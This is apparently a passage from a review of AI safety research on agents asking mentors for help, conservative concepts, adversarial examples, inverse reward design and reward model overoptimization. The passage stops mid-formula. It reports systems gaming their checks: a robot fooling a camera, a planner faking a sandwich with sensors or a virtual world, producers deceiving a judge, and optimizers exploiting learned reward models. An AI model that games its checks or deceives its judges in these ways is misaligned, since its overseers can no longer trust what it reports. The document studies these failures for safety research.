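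The agent avoids unprecedented good events for the same reason, but it can still improve on its mentor in ordinary ways. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, even though heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often.

The true world must be among the models, and the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. The results about reward and asking describe only the long run and give no rate. They also compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would earn from the agent's current position, so an agent already in Hell would satisfy them. Of the results, only the one about unprecedented events is a safeguard against entering Hell.

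### Asking in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues give an explicit rate for infinitely many states. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the agent's initial state, so if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret keeps growing for the rest of the run.

Their main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action in s. The assumption is that

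|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for some constant L. Suppose a mentor has shown what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and the agent now sees a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, copying the earlier action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01.

The proof builds the agent in three stages, each reducing a harder problem to an easier one. As an example, we use a run of T = 10⁸ steps with states that differ in only one dimension, and we ignore constants and logarithms.

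The starting point is an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's actions and would make at most one mistake if it saw the mentor's action after every step. In the first reduction, it sees only a random 1% of those actions, which requires a million questions. The learner can expect at most one mistake on the steps it asks about, and since those are a random 1% of all steps, it can expect at most about 100 mistakes overall.

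The second reduction makes these mistakes less harmful. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has ever taken the same action in a state within a small distance ε of the current one, and asks for help if not. With ε = 0.0001 and L = 1, each remaining mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe, so 100 mistakes add at most 0.01. The check requires roughly 10,000 more questions for each possible action, because it takes about that many points at this spacing to cover a line of length 1.

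The third reduction turns a limit on the risk of irreversible mistakes into a limit on lost reward, without changing the agent. The most an agent can lose through an irreversible mistake is all the reward in the run, so with a total risk of 0.01 it loses at most about 1% of the run's reward on average, or a million steps' worth. For average regret to approach zero as the run gets longer, the total risk must approach zero too, since a fixed 1% risk would leave average regret at about 1%.

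The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, which is the realizability assumption again. The class must also be learnable. For example, it is enough if an ordinary learner would make only a limited number of mistakes while learning any policy in the class, as in the mistake-bound model.

### The cost of dimension

The final theorem bounds the regret by a constant times

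L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × d log T

where n is the number of dimensions in which states can differ and d measures the complexity of the policy class. (There is an extra term if states come from a random distribution instead of an adversary.) The number of questions has the same power of T. Dividing by T gives an average regret of roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)), so reaching 1% takes 100^(2n+2) steps.

| Dimensions | Regret grows as | Steps to reach 10% average regret | Steps to reach 1% |
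|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, 10⁸ steps take about three years, while 10⁴⁴ steps would take more than 10²⁶ times the age of the universe.

The table leaves out L, d, the logarithm and other constants, and the real bound is worse. Even with L = d = 1, the logarithm alone raises the figure for one dimension from 10⁸ steps to about 10¹⁴.

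The agent doesn't become self-sufficient quickly either. Over 10⁸ steps in ten dimensions, the formula allows it to ask for help on about 43% of them.

This happens because the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, as it did for the papaya novelty detector. Irreversible mistakes aren't the cause. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state environments where the agent can recover from every mistake.

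The formula is an upper limit, so an agent may do much better if the states it meets fill only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. But they call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

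### What counts as similar?

The agent only has to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state in which the mentor helped. It doesn't need to know L or have a full description of the state space. Plaut and colleagues compare measuring this distance to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, but existing detectors are far from perfect, especially when the novelty is subtle.

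The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. Suppose the risk of cancer jumps when a spot is larger than 3 mm. A measure based on size alone treats 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same, so the agent will copy the wrong action without asking. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better measure would put the two spots far apart. It would, but its designer would have to know where the danger begins, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor.

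The problem gets harder as the dimension n grows. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so the table above shows that raw images are unworkable. A compact summary of the image would lower n, but it might leave out the one feature that matters. The agent still needs some measure of similarity, because Plaut and colleagues report that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even for simple classes of mentor policies.

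### Can the mentor be trusted?

All three approaches either assume a safe mentor or make the agent only as safe as its mentor. Kosoy assumes that the advisor avoids every trap in every state. Cohen and Hutter's agent probably won't cause a new catastrophe, but the mentor still can when it takes over. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into a trap incurs no regret.

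This is more worrying because the agent asks about unusual cases, which may be unusual for the mentor too. Suppose 1% of cases are strange, and a doctor gets 5% of those wrong but only 0.01% of the rest. Her overall error rate is about 0.06%, but if the agent sends her only the strange cases, she gets 5% of its questions wrong.

It also matters whether the mentor supervises the agent or acts in its place. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions by accident. Having the mentor choose the action solves this problem, because a person can avoid a complicated failure without understanding it. But if the agent hands over control late, the mentor may have to start from a situation the mentor would never have got into.

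### Asking for help in robotics

In an early experiment with language models, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and scores all five. It keeps the options that score above a cut-off, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

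KnowNo sets the cut-off using about 400 labelled scenarios. If the target is 90%, there is a 99% chance that the labelled scenarios produce a cut-off at which the robot completes at least 90% of new tasks with the person's help. This guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and that the person always answers correctly.

A plan with several steps needs more care, because ten independent steps that are each right 95% of the time would all be right only about 60% of the time. The robot's steps also aren't i.i.d., because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole plan as one example and score it by its least confident correct step. In the required share of plans, the resulting cut-off keeps every correct step.

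In experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the comparison methods. This is useful, but the guarantee is an average over tasks and counts harmless and irreversible failures equally. If several options remain and all are wrong, the robot asks for help and the person can stop it, but if the only option left is to put the metal bowl in the microwave, the robot does so without asking.

### Asking for help in games

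*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent would ask for help at the right moment in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, but in the test it could be anywhere. The trained agent ran to the right and ignored the coin. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

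Trinh and colleagues ran the agent on 1,000 test levels for each method of deciding when to ask. A second agent, trained on levels like the test levels, acted as the mentor and supplied one action whenever the first agent asked. Five of the methods measured how unsure the first agent was about its next action, and all five improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and seldom when it passed the coin.

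Two other methods used a novelty detector, one on the screen image and the other on the agent's internal features. Both did better than the action-based methods, though the image detector only barely. Trinh and colleagues also tried having the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step. This clearly beat the action-based methods and roughly matched the novelty detectors. They suspect that random asking brings in the mentor early in the level, before the agent has gone wrong.

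To find out how much better the agent could do, they also trained two models directly on the test levels to decide when it should ask for help. Both did far better than every other method. With the model that took the screen as input, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the model that took only the original agent's internal features, it asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges.

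Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features didn't represent the coin. The coin had never mattered in training, because running to the right was enough. A novelty detector that uses those features can't detect that the coin has moved, so a compact summary can fail as a measure of similarity.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in a larger comparison across other environments, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They introduced YRC-Bench, which tests whether an agent can learn when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including simple mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. The agent never interacts with the expert during training. It is tested on unfamiliar tasks, where each step under the expert's control carries a penalty.

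No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. That alone is weak evidence about reliability, since a method that came second everywhere would have no wins. But asking at random, with a tuned probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on the agent's confidence in its actions significantly outperformed a novelty detector in ten environments, whereas the novelty detector had done better in the CoinRun study.

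Choosing a threshold is difficult when there is no expert to practise with. Danesh and colleagues simulated the test by training a weakened version of the agent and having the full version act as the expert on the training tasks. This worked fairly well, since selecting policies by their true test performance barely improved the results in most environments. But they excluded environments where they couldn't build a realistic simulation, so the method may work less well in general.

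In ten environments, performance rose substantially when Danesh and colleagues replaced the candidate rules for asking for help with neural networks trained on the test tasks. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple. Part of the gain may also come from the networks' access to the expert and the test tasks, which an agent in real use wouldn't have.

In the CoinRun experiments, the mentor's action replaced the agent's, but the agent learned nothing from it and would have needed the same help the next time. The agents in the theory do learn from each answer, which is why they ask less and less.

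The success of random asking also depends on the mentor having many chances to correct the agent. In Heaven or Hell, the mentor has only one chance, so an agent that asks on a random 10% of steps has a 90% chance of making its choice without help.

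## What is a conservative concept, and can it be made precise?

An agent has less need of a mentor if it rarely strays from what it knows. A conservative concept applies this idea to the things a system makes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and helped write its 2016 agenda, describes such concepts in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. (Arbital was a reference site with many articles on AI alignment.) If someone tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category of numbers, while 4, 14 and 28 don't, at least four rules fit the examples.

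| Rule | Members from 1 to 100 | Simple? | Narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 50 | Yes | No |
| Odd from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Prime from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly less | Slightly more |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | Completely |

The rule "odd" also accepts 9⁹⁹⁹, which has 954 digits and little in common with the examples. The bare list excludes such numbers but can never supply a new member. Yudkowsky wants a rule like one of the two in the middle.

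### Neither the simplest rule nor the smallest

Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept a tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make than a usable one. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it would report that it can't make screwdrivers.

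In Yudkowsky's version, the burrito problem, a system sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the ten contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that fits them need not exclude it. The trainer could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might still use ricin, and after a ricin example it might still use radioactive iodine. Nobody can list every poison, but the five good burritos contain none, so a system that stays close enough to them avoids poisons its trainer never thought of.

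Commenters on Arbital asked whether this was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, perhaps 100 times the penalty for false negatives. Such a penalty applies only to mistakes on the training examples. The rule "odd" correctly rejects 4, 14 and 28, so it has no false positives there and incurs no penalty, however heavy. Yudkowsky replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the learner has to stay close to the positive examples even where no negative example rules out a broader concept.

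### Judging burritos instead of pictures of burritos

Two burritos can look identical on camera even if only one is poisonous. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary drawn around the causes of the sensory data (the burritos themselves) rather than around the images.

In the discussion below Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Christiano gives a small example of what can go wrong. Researchers had shown a robot how to put a block in a slot and trained it to recognise success. The robot then held the block far from the slot, but where it appeared to be in the slot on camera. Christiano thought the researchers had solved the problem by adding data on the robot's joint positions.

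Taylor and colleagues doubt that extra sensors will be enough for highly capable systems. They sketch a different method for a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. A person first puts a real sandwich there, which gives the system a reference state G. The system summarises any state S of the world as a short list of numbers, φ(S), and prefers states for which φ(S) is close to φ(G).

Everything then depends on φ. Suppose the system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The readings match those from a real sandwich, but moving the camera would reveal the trick. If φ must include whatever helps predict future readings, it should give the real sandwich and the fake one different summaries.

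This fails if the system connects its sensors to a virtual world of its own design, because all the later readings can then match too. Taylor and colleagues suggest also requiring φ to change slowly. Just before entering the virtual world, the system could still have discovered that there was no sandwich, so φ was far from φ(G). A slowly changing φ can't reach φ(G) in one step. They present this as a research direction and have no proof or experiment to support it.

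### Familiar methods

Yudkowsky extends the idea from products to methods and calls this conservative planning. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook a burrito instead of designing nanomachines to assemble one. In another example, a system watches human players run around in a computer game and then has to move a box across a room. It can fly, but it stays on the ground because the players did.

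Keeping to familiar methods is also a backup safeguard against a badly specified goal. If a system has to paint cars pink and finds a loophole in its instructions, it may plan to take stars apart to make more cars and paint. Nothing in earlier approved plans resembles that step, so a conservative planner would not take it automatically. An unfamiliar step is sometimes the best option, and the planner could then flag it for a person to check, which applies abstention to one step of a plan instead of a whole question.

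A plan that uses only familiar methods can still be bad. Yudkowsky considers a system with the goal of producing smiles. A conservative concept might limit it to smiles on people who feel pleasure, and conservative planning might limit it to existing drugs, but it could still give people heroin. He offers conservatism as one safeguard among several.

### Accepting what every rule accepts

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues suggested the simplest way to make the idea precise, which is to accept only cases that every rule consistent with the examples accepts. If the hypothesis class contains the first three rules in the table, the learner accepts the primes from 3 to 19, which adds 7, 11 and 17 to the examples. If the class also contains the bare list, the learner accepts nothing beyond the examples.

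A limit on the complexity of rules would exclude the list, but complexity depends on the language the learner writes its rules in. A commenter on Arbital asked whether the list is really more complicated than "all primes between 3 and 19". The prime rule is short in a language that has a word for "prime", but without that word the learner has to define it, which may take more space than listing four numbers. In that case, any limit loose enough to allow the prime rule also allows the list, and the concept covers only the examples. A stricter limit excludes both and leaves the nine odd numbers.

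Likewise, unanimous prediction could answer new questions about US geography only because its class of translation rules was so restricted, and nobody knows of a similarly restricted class of rules for identifying burritos.

### The smallest region that holds most of the examples

A second approach, one-class classification, needs only positive examples. The learner picks a type of shape, such as a ball or a box, and finds the smallest one that contains most of the examples, perhaps 95%. Leaving out a few keeps a single outlier from enlarging the region. Engineers use such methods to detect anomalies, and Taylor and colleagues thought better anomaly detection would help with conservative concepts.

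Which region is smallest depends on how the learner measures size. Suppose four screwdrivers are 1, 2, 10 and 12 inches long and the region has to hold three of them. The narrowest range runs from 1 to 10 inches, since its width is 9 and the range from 2 to 12 has a width of 10. If the learner uses ratios instead, the range from 2 to 12 is smaller because it covers a factor of six instead of ten, and the 1-inch screwdriver becomes an outlier. Open space risk has the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as "far".

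The choice of shape also matters. A ball that contains both flat-bladed and cross-headed screwdrivers also contains tips halfway between the two, which may not turn either kind of screw. Using a separate ball for each kind would fix this. But if the learner may use any number of balls, it can put a tiny one around each example, which reduces the concept to a list of the examples.

A learner with many features also has to be very permissive about each one, or it will reject almost every real example. Suppose it takes 500 independent measurements of each object and, for each measurement, allows the range that covers 99% of real screwdrivers. Only about 0.7% of real screwdrivers fall within all 500 ranges (0.99⁵⁰⁰). For the learner to accept 99% of real screwdrivers, each range has to cover about 99.998% of them.

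### The size principle

Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, treats the examples as evidence about how large the category is. If someone draws n examples at random from a category h with |h| members, the probability of getting those particular examples X is

p(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

provided that they all belong to h, and zero otherwise. This is the size principle. Smaller categories make the examples more probable, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

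For the numbers from 1 to 100, the odds in favour of "odd from 3 to 19" over "odd" are (50/9)⁴, or about 950 to 1. If the category were all odd numbers, four random members would be unlikely to all be 19 or less. But by the same formula, the odds in favour of the list of four examples over "odd from 3 to 19" are (9/4)⁴, or about 26 to 1. Used alone, the size principle always gives the highest likelihood to the set containing only the examples.

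The prior, which is the probability the learner gives each rule before seeing any examples, stops the shrinkage. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from 100, but only 1,275 ranges of odd numbers, such as "odd from 3 to 19". Suppose the learner splits its prior evenly between lists of four and odd ranges, and evenly within each group. Each list then starts out about 3,000 times less probable than each range, so "odd from 3 to 19" is still 120 times more probable than the list after the four examples. The list would become more probable only if the first ten draws all came from the same four numbers, and by then a person would also suspect that the rule allowed only those four.

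The learner can calculate the probability that a number belongs to the category by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that accept it, so it doesn't have to choose one rule. This prior gives the following results for numbers the learner hasn't seen.

| Number | Probability of belonging |
|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% |
| 21 | 72% |
| 45 | 6% |
| 99 | 0.04% |

The 72% for 21 is surprisingly high for a method that prefers small categories. "Odd from 3 to 19" is the most probable single rule, but many slightly wider ranges are nearly as probable. With twenty examples between 3 and 19 instead of four, the figure for 21 falls to about 13%.

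A conservative learner also needs a cut-off for how likely a number must be to belong before the learner accepts it. With a cut-off of 99%, it accepts the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19. With a cut-off of 99.9%, it accepts only the four examples. It rejects 7, which is 99.86% likely to belong, because the bare list of examples has a probability of about 0.14%. So the size principle can produce a sensible conservative concept only with a suitable prior and cut-off.

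Tenenbaum developed the size principle to explain how people generalize. He showed eight people examples from number categories and asked them how likely other numbers were to belong. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they overwhelmingly accepted multiples of ten and rejected everything else, although the examples also fit "multiples of five" and "even numbers". The principle favours multiples of ten over multiples of five by 16 to 1 and over even numbers by 625 to 1.

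Over the whole experiment, Tenenbaum's model predicted people's judgements with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). A learner that always picked the smallest rule that fitted the examples reached only 0.47. Tenenbaum calls this learner "too conservative" as a model of people when there is only one example or when many rules of similar size fit. But a designer worried about poison might accept a rule narrower than a person's, as long as the system can still produce a burrito.

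Tenenbaum's model included 5,083 rules, which were either ranges of numbers or familiar mathematical properties such as "square" or "multiple of three". It left out rules such as "powers of two, except 32". He chose these two kinds of rule partly because they appeared in an analysis of which digits people consider similar, so human judgements of similarity shaped the model before it was given any examples. This fits the argument in Poth's *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (2022) that Bayesian generalization complements explanations based on similarity rather than replacing them.

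### What the burritos are evidence of

The size principle assumes that the examples are random draws from the category. In Yudkowsky's number example, a questioner picks the numbers and hears "yes" or "no" to each. The category doesn't influence which numbers come up, so every rule that fits the answers makes them equally probable, and the 950 to 1 advantage disappears. A trainer who picks good burritos to show the system is closer to Tenenbaum's assumption. But if all five come from the same restaurant, the system may conclude that burritos have to come from there.

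Rare dangers are also a problem, because their absence from the examples is weak evidence if they were unlikely to appear anyway. Suppose half of all burrito-like objects are poisonous. Five safe examples then favour "safe burrito" over "burrito-like object" by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If only 1% are poisonous, the same five examples give odds of about 1.05 to 1, and the learner would need 299 safe examples to reach 20 to 1.

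The right percentage depends on what the learner counts. Almost none of the burritos on sale are poisonous, but a large share of all the arrangements of matter that would pass for a burrito might be. The second count is more useful here because a capable system could choose any of those arrangements. It is also much harder, and the learner can do it only if it can describe how toxic arrangements differ from safe ones. All three formalizations share this limitation. If the features record only shape, colour and weight, the poisoned burrito has the same description as the safe one, and no rule, region or prior can separate them.

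### Would an uncertain learner be conservative anyway?

Christiano questioned whether conservative concepts need special techniques. In the discussion on Arbital, he suggested that a learner should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and produce the thing most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like thing possible. This works well in the number example. Every odd range that fits the examples contains 7, while the ranges that reach 45 have a combined probability of only about 6%, so the learner chooses 7 over 45.

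Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that this would always happen. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. The learner might remove every trace of staleness, or go further in whatever direction separates stale burritos from fresh ones. It might also learn to model the people who label burritos, then build a strange object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is a burrito.

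An example shows when he would be right about the first case. Give each burrito a freshness score, with stale examples at 2 and 3 and fresh ones at 7 and 8. If every rule has the form "fresher than some cut-off", all the rules that fit these examples accept a score of 1,000, so the learner is certain that this is a burrito. If the learner also considers rules with an upper limit, many of the rules that fit reject 1,000, but all of them accept 7.5. Uncertainty therefore makes the learner cautious only if it already considers rules under which a burrito can be too fresh.

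Yudkowsky granted that a learner with enough imagination might turn out to be conservative, especially if it tried to satisfy all its hypotheses instead of maximizing their average. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent (2020) later chose plans in a similar way, picking the one with the best worst case across its most probable models. But Yudkowsky thought that for systems not far beyond human ability, building in conservatism directly might be easier than supplying all the right hypotheses.

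Christiano replied by distinguishing two situations. In one, people simply hope that the system will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and he felt "hopeless" about that. In the other, people have a judge, a process they can run to determine whether something is a burrito, and training can reward the system according to the judge's verdicts. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the system can then earn high reward by making only definite burritos, and nobody has to design a conservative concept for it.

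The disagreement is then about the judge. Yudkowsky asked whether the judge was supposed to be a machine that nobody could tamper with and that detected even poisons its builders didn't know about. He thought generalizing cautiously from sample burritos was a much simpler problem than defining such a test. Christiano answered that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the system it judges. If the judge checks a random 1% of the work, it can use 50 times as much computation on each item as the system did and increase total computation by only half. It can also examine each step of a plan before the system carries it out, and inspect the system's computation.

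Christiano conceded that a producer might still deceive a smarter judge by thinking of something that the judge doesn't, and he called this the biggest open problem for his approach. Both proposals can therefore miss a danger that nobody foresaw, because Yudkowsky's learner needs features that capture the danger and Christiano's judge has to notice it. Experiments with reward models, which act as judges in the training of language models, give some evidence of how well Christiano's approach works.

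Christiano also objected that a conservative system would be at a disadvantage against competitors that use any method that works. He therefore preferred to look first for better ways to make systems imitate people.

### Extending a concept instead of narrowing it

A narrow concept isn't always a cautious one. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation*. People once defined death as the heart stopping, but an AI police officer with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. In the past, a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so it didn't matter which of these the definition used. Modern medicine made it possible for one to occur without the others, and doctors now generally define death as brain death.

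A conservative concept of death might require all the old signs at once. It would correctly treat the transplant patient as alive, but it would also treat a brain-dead patient as alive while a machine kept the heart beating. A system meant to prevent deaths would have no reason to prevent the ones this narrow concept excludes. A narrow concept is safer when it describes what a system may make, such as a burrito, but a broad one is safer when it describes what the system must avoid.

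Franklin and colleagues call the breakdown of a concept in new conditions model splintering. Their remedy is concept extrapolation, extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, explains the approach in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI alignment research podcast AXRP. In his main example, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then discovers that it can change the words. The learner should do the following:

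1. Notice that two features that always went together, the expression and the word, can now come apart.
2. Generate several candidates for what the reward might have meant, such as "smiling face" and "the word 'happy'".
3. Choose between the candidates, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

The first step partly answers the question of which features to use. Armstrong describes a task with two handwritten digits in each picture, one above the other. In the labelled pictures, the digits are always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every small curve of a zero is also enough to classify these pictures. Unlabelled pictures can show which division matters. If many of them have a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits can differ, while the curves within each digit still appear together. A conservative learner could use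 the same information to choose its features. This helps only with differences present in the unlabelled data, so it would not reveal toxicity if no burrito in the data was poisonous.

For the third step, Armstrong suggests being conservative across the candidates by giving each diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their values. Suppose a system has ten units of resources to divide between making videos of happy people, v, and making people happy, h. If it maximizes 100v + h, it spends everything on videos. If it maximizes log(100v) + log(h), it spends five units on each, because the factor of 100 only adds a constant to the total. This keeps one candidate from taking all the resources, but half still go to pointless videos.

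Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that candidates can also be exact opposites. Someone who wants a high bank balance might "really" want a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. The blockchain keeps reaching new lengths, so past data can't rule this out, and no compromise satisfies both candidates. Armstrong agreed that the method doesn't work with strictly opposed values. He would set such candidates aside unless something in the person's behaviour suggested a reversal, partly because they are more complicated and partly because other human values don't behave that way. The prior played the same role in the example of the four numbers, so concept extrapolation still needs some prior view of which rules are reasonable.

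Armstrong thinks that choosing between candidates is the easier part, and that asking a person to choose is only a stopgap for current systems. He considers getting the right candidate onto the list one of the biggest challenges. The explanation that best fits a set of happy videos is always "videos like these". He believes, but has not proved, that any system with a good model of the world would rank "actual happy people" not far behind that explanation and far ahead of the movements of Jupiter's moons.

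He has a mathematical framework for comparing one model of the world with its replacement, and it covers everything from repainted cars to revolutions in physics. The framework is so general that he can easily construct toy worlds where concept extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He therefore thinks experiments are needed to find out whether concept extrapolation works with real human values, and his own had begun with image classifiers.

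## Does a conservative concept hold when an optimizer searches it?

A concept will include a few bad things no matter how carefully someone draws its boundary. How much they matter depends on how the system chooses from everything inside the boundary.

Suppose a burrito filter wrongly accepts one poisonous design per million it checks. A search through a billion designs will find about 1,000 of these errors. If they always score highest, the search is certain to return one, but if poison has no effect on the score, the chance of returning one is one in a million.

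Most real cases are probably in between. Suppose the score measures how cheap a design is, and safe designs' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Poisonous designs have the same average score but a standard deviation of 2, because they can use ingredients that safe ones can't, some very cheap and some very expensive.

| Designs searched | Poisonous designs accepted, on average | Chance that the top-scoring design is poisonous |
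|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 68% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | Over 99.9% |

The filter has the same error rate in every row, but a longer search makes that error rate more dangerous because extreme scores come mostly from the group with the wider spread, even when that group is tiny.

Narrowing the concept helps. If the filter accepted only one poisonous design in a billion, the 68% would fall to about 0.1%. But a search a thousand times longer would raise it to about 17%.

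### Adversarial examples

The standard demonstration of this problem is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. When the input is a photograph, a person usually can't see the difference.

A simple linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total score by about 0.055, because most of the changes cancel out. Raising the numbers with positive weights by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 moves the score by 3.07, about 55 times as far, because every change increases the score. A test with random noise would have suggested that the classifier was very stable.

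Many neural networks are linear within small regions, though not overall, so an attacker can calculate which way to nudge each pixel. The attacker can also be a program, since searching for the design with the highest "burrito" score involves much the same calculation.

A novelty detector can fail in the same way. It also gives each input a score, so an optimizer can search for inputs that score well on both the classifier and the detector. The fooling images in the OpenMax tests were easier to catch because nobody had optimized them to pass the detector.

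### When the designer forgot the lava

The mistake can also be in the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this with the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought of, and drives through it because nothing in its reward function penalizes lava.

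Their remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. A designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces good behaviour *in the environment she had in mind*. In symbols, if w\* is the true set of weights on the features of the terrain, the probability that she writes a particular reward function is proportional to

exp(β × w\* · φ)

where φ lists the average amounts of each feature that the robot encounters in training when it follows that reward function, and β measures how good she is at writing them. There is no lava in training, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the true weight on lava has no effect on this probability. Her reward function therefore says nothing about lava, and the robot keeps every lava weight that it considered possible at the start.

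The agent still has to plan cautiously. Suppose it earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point for each step, and the possible weights for crossing lava are −10, 0 and 10.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, one across lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| 8 steps, no lava | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes the average reward drives through the lava, as it would have with Alice's original reward function, while one that maximizes the worst-case reward goes around it.

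Worst-case planning needs a common reference point for the candidate rewards. Adding 100 points to every route under "lava is −10" wouldn't change which route scores highest under that candidate, but the short route would then have a worst case of 6 and the robot would take it. Of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, setting the average features from training to zero worked best, perhaps because their test maps were similar to the training maps. They also found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step. The robot has a limited sample of candidate rewards, and a worst case for the whole route accounts for every hazard only if a single candidate penalizes them all.

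In the harder version of the experiment, the robot had no "lava" feature. Each type of terrain produced 50 numbers, and the reward function came from a linear fit to 1,000 examples each of target, dirt and grass. Lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot ran into lava less often than one that took the reward function literally.

Both did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier whose only labels were target, dirt and grass. The classifier had to give each patch of lava one of these labels, and there was a good chance it would label at least one as target.

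The method shares two limitations with conservative concepts. First, a robot that avoids lava because its value is unknown will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. Second, the method needs at least one candidate reward function that can penalize the danger. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward function would describe what Alice wants.

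### Optimizing a learned judge

Lavaland is a small grid, so we can't use it to study what happens under a long search. Language models are a better test. Developers often train them with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model has the same role as the judge in Christiano's burrito example.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how much optimization such a judge can withstand in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model for the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

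The two ways to optimize are reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

To measure how far optimization had moved the model, they used KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of

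log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

d(α − βd)

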